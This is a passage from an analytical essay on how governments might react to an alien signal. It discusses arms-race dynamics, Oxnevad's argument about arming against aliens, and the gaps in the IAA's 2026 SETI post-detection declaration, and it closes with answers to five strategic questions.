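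For governments, this resembles the shared disaster in the model, and racing to run the program first would again lead them to take fewer precautions. Openness makes the danger harder to contain here. Hippke and Learned think people could contain a harmful message only if it were received once, in one place. After publication, one careless reader with a computer could cause the disaster, and rivals would find that computer much harder to detect or sabotage than a large AI data centre.

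### Arming against aliens

Governments might also respond by preparing to fight the sender. *The Truth is Mostly Right Here* (Oxnevad, 2021) considers what would happen if states armed as though an alien threat existed. It is about unexplained objects in the sky, not signals, and its claim covers only the time before anyone has openly confirmed a threat. The article is theoretical and has no data.

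Oxnevad argues that an alien threat would justify an almost unlimited military build-up, because nobody could say how much was enough. The threat would also let a state tell its rivals that the new weapons were not meant for them. Intelligence agencies would have no foreign language or history to study, so they would have to assume that aliens think like people. He believes this would worsen the security dilemma, but that states should prepare anyway because being wrong could mean extinction.

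The excuse would probably not reassure anyone for long, because a weapon in orbit can hit targets on Earth whatever its owner says it is for. In Richardson's equations, fear of aliens would increase each state's grievance. Doubling the grievance in the earlier example would raise each state's final level of arms from 100 units to 200. A confirmed signal would make the excuse more believable, but a signal from 200 light-years away would be a poor reason to arm quickly.

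### What the 2026 declaration asks of scientists

In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), an association of space specialists, adopted its first set of principles for handling a detection. A draft on replying to a signal followed in 1995, and a shorter version of the original principles in 2010 (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025, *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*). The IAA (2026) has now adopted an updated Declaration of Principles. Its SETI committee approved the text in a vote that ended in January (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026, *A new version of the SETI protocols*).

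Under the draft of September 2025, discoverers should check the evidence, ideally with other organisations and different instruments. They need not disclose these checks while they are under way. Once they have confirmed the discovery, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN secretary-general. They should store the data in at least two places in different parts of the world and let others check it. Nobody should reply before international consultations through the United Nations. The principles cover alien objects in space as well as signals, but not unexplained sightings in the Earth's atmosphere.

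Scientists have good reason to follow most of this. Unlike Szilard's plan for secrecy, the declaration lets discoverers make the first announcement, and they need other observatories to confirm their claim anyway.

The draft does not bind states, because no state has agreed to it. Cooper (2026) notes in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes and social media?* that it has no legal standing to forbid anything. Garrett and colleagues decided not to invite signatures even from scientific institutions, because they saw the principles as the shared responsibility of everyone in the field. Under the draft, scientists should also obey the relevant laws, which could include one that lets a government classify their discovery. It would be easiest for a government to step in while scientists are still checking the evidence and have no duty to announce it.

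The declaration has even less influence over a military listening station, whose staff answer to their government. Michael Garrett, who chairs the IAA's SETI committee, expects that even in astronomy the discoverer will more likely be someone who is looking for something else and may not know the rules. A treaty could close some of these gaps, but Cooper and Donlin found in 2022 that the United Nations had shown no interest in one.

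### Answers to the five questions

1. **Who would have made the discovery?** The sender would be an outsider to every government on Earth. The astronomers who detected the signal would usually be outsiders too, but not if they worked for a military or intelligence agency.

2. **Which governments would learn of it, and when?** If civilian astronomers found it, all governments would probably know by the time the evidence was confirmed, and perhaps earlier through leaks. If an intelligence agency found it, or if it came only once, a single government might know for years.

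3. **What would it prove?** A confirmed signal would prove that another civilisation had existed when the signal left. It would prove a technology feasible only if people could observe or test it, and it would supply instructions only if they could understand and use them. It would not show that any rival on Earth had the technology.

4. **Would governments answer the discovery or a rival?** Early research would mostly answer the message. A race to build weapons, or an attempt at a monopoly, would also depend on what governments expected their rivals to do, and those expectations could be wrong.

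5. **Would deterrence stop states from building the technology, from using it, or from neither?** It would probably discourage use between nuclear powers, unless the new technology could prevent retaliation. It would be unlikely to stop states from building something from an open message, and could do almost nothing about a hidden one. Whether it would restrain the sender depends on motives that nobody on Earth could know.
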